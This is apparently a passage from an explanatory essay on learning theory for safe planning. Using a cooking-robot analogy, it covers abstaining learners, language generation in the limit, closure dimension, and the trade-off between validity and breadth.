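The cook's rule is one of the candidates for the second rule. If the first rule were wrong about more than a share ε of the remaining inputs, the algorithm would find the cook's rule, or another that disagrees with the first rule as much, and continue. So when it stops, the first rule is wrong about at most a share ε of the remaining inputs. The algorithm also never abstains on a labelled example, so it probably abstains on few new inputs from the ordinary source.

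With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors among the new inputs and the share of abstentions among ordinary inputs are each at most

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension. For weighted scores over 30 numbers, d is 31, so 10% of each with 95% confidence takes about 110,000 labelled meals and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some classes need a number of examples proportional to d/ε², so the bound can't be improved much in general.

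With a fixed number of examples, halving the limit on errors roughly doubles the limit on abstentions. The planner that picked the best of 100,000 plans needed an error rate of about one in ten million. Reaching that rate while abstaining on 10% of ordinary meals would take roughly a million times the 110,000 examples.

The limit on abstentions covers only ordinary meals. If the planner's meals differ from them by a total variation distance of 30%, the learner may abstain on up to 40% of the planner's meals. If the two don't overlap, it may abstain on all of the planner's meals. A conservative designer would want this, but it could leave the robot with nothing to cook.

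The learner needs the unlabelled inputs because some dangers are visible only when many inputs are examined together. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before COVID-19 to detect abnormal lung scans. Each new scan might look normal to it, but a large cluster of similar scans is suspicious. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, an adversary repeatedly submitted letters that the classifier misread. The simplest version of their method kept its accuracy high, and most of the letters it rejected were the adversary's.

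A planner could easily supply such a batch, since it can write thousands of plans before carrying any out, but a single dangerous plan is enough to do harm. Suppose the class allows one unsafe state and the robot's first rule is that everything is safe. The algorithm finds the rule that excludes the poisoned meal if that meal makes up a fifth of the batch, but ignores it if it appears only once among 110,000 meals. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan may then choose the poisoned meal.

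### Making dinner without knowing the rule

The robot has to make acceptable dinners, and it may be able to do that without learning which other dinners are acceptable. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that generating valid examples can be much easier than identifying the whole set. It uses Gold's setting, in which a learner can't identify every regular language from approved strings, but the learner only has to produce new strings that are all valid from some point on. The paper proves that one algorithm can do this for any list of languages, even an infinite one, if each language contains infinitely many strings.

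For example, suppose the cook's rule is either "stir any number of times" or "stir an even number of times". If every approved plan has an even number of stirs, the robot may never learn which rule is correct. It can still stir an even number of times, which both rules allow.

With a longer list, a robot that uses the first language that fits the examples can get stuck on one that is too broad, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out. For example, "any number of times" fits every example, so if it came before the correct language, the robot would never move past it. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, as summarised in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the robot instead builds a chain of languages that fit, each contained in the ones before it. After n examples, it uses the last language in the chain that is among the first n on the list. The correct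 language eventually joins the chain, and every later language in the chain is contained in it, so the robot can safely use the correct language or any later one.

Suppose the list of rules is "any number", "even numbers", "multiples of four", "multiples of eight" and so on, and the correct rule is multiples of four. The robot may wrongly stir five times after one example and six times after two. From the third example on, it stirs only in multiples of four, or in multiples of some larger power of two if those also fit.

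The robot can't tell when it has reached that point, which makes the guarantee unsuitable for a kitchen. Suppose the class allows at most one unsafe state and there are infinitely many possible meals. A robot that never repeats a meal then makes at most one mistake, so it succeeds in the limit without learning anything, but that mistake can poison a guest.

### Closure dimension

A safer guarantee fixes the number of examples in advance. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) defines the closure dimension as the largest number of different examples whose closure, the set of things every remaining rule accepts, can still be finite. With one more different example, the closure is infinite, so the robot always has something new and acceptable to make. A class has such a number exactly when its closure dimension is finite.

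Suppose the cook follows one of two rules. One allows toast, porridge and every soup, and the other allows toast, porridge and every salad. There are infinitely many soups and salads. After the cook approves toast and porridge, both rules still fit, and they have no other dish in common, so the robot can't safely make a new one. Any third dish the cook approves is a soup or a salad, which shows which rule the cook follows. The closure dimension is therefore 2, and three different examples are always enough.

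The closure dimension can be zero even if most of the boundary is impossible to learn. Suppose the robot knows that every soup is safe and that any set of mushroom dishes could be safe too. It needs an example of each mushroom dish to learn which ones are safe, but it can make new soups from the start. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that being able to learn a class from labelled examples doesn't imply being able to generate from it, or the reverse. Some classes are easy to learn from labelled examples but have an infinite closure dimension.

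One extra candidate rule can destroy this advantage. The cook might instead allow every mushroom dish and no soup. If all the approved meals so far contain mushrooms, a soup might be unsafe, and so might any new mushroom dish. However many mushroom dishes the robot has seen, there is no new dish it can safely make until the cook approves a soup. Asking about a single soup would tell the robot whether the extra rule is the right one. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that, when the robot can ask questions, combining two learnable classes gives another learnable class.

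With a finite number of states, a closure can't be infinite, but the robot can still have plenty to make long before it knows the boundary. Suppose 10 of 30 facts are real conditions, and each of the other 20 is equally likely to be true or false, independently, in an approved meal. The robot learns by crossing out conditions:

| Approved meals | Average number of states the robot accepts | Ordinary meals it refuses |
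|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,300 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 73,000 | 93% |
| 5 | 556,000 | 47% |
| 8 | 970,000 | 8% |

After two examples, the robot would refuse almost everything the cook makes, but it could still serve a different safe meal every day for nine years.

### Valid but useless

The robot may have to keep its range narrow to stay safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their algorithm's early mistakes to hallucination in language models, and its later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. They ask whether a generator must give up breadth to produce valid output.

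Later work found that a generator often must leave out part of the language to keep its output valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows this for a large family of language models that learn from random examples. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) identifies which lists of languages allow a generator to cover the whole language and stay valid. The trade-off makes sense because a robot that produced every acceptable meal and nothing else would have found the boundary. In the stirring example, a robot that has seen only even numbers of stirs can't cover "any number of times" without risking an odd number.

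A robot can meet the standard for generation with infinitely many valid plans that don't achieve what anyone needs. For example, it could carry out "wash the board once", then "wash the board twice" and so on, but none of these plans makes dinner. The robot is useful only if its closure contains a plan that achieves what someone asked for. Otherwise, it needs more examples or has to ask about a flagged step.

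Li, Raman and Tewari extend their theory to requests, where the robot needs enough approved examples for each kind of request before it can reliably fulfil new ones of that kind. If each kind takes three examples, 1,000 kinds take at most 3,000. But if 30 yes/no features describe a request, there are about a billion kinds, and the robot may need more than three billion examples. To avoid this, the robot has to learn something about other guests' dinners from a dinner approved for one guest, as it can when the cook applies the same few conditions to everyone.
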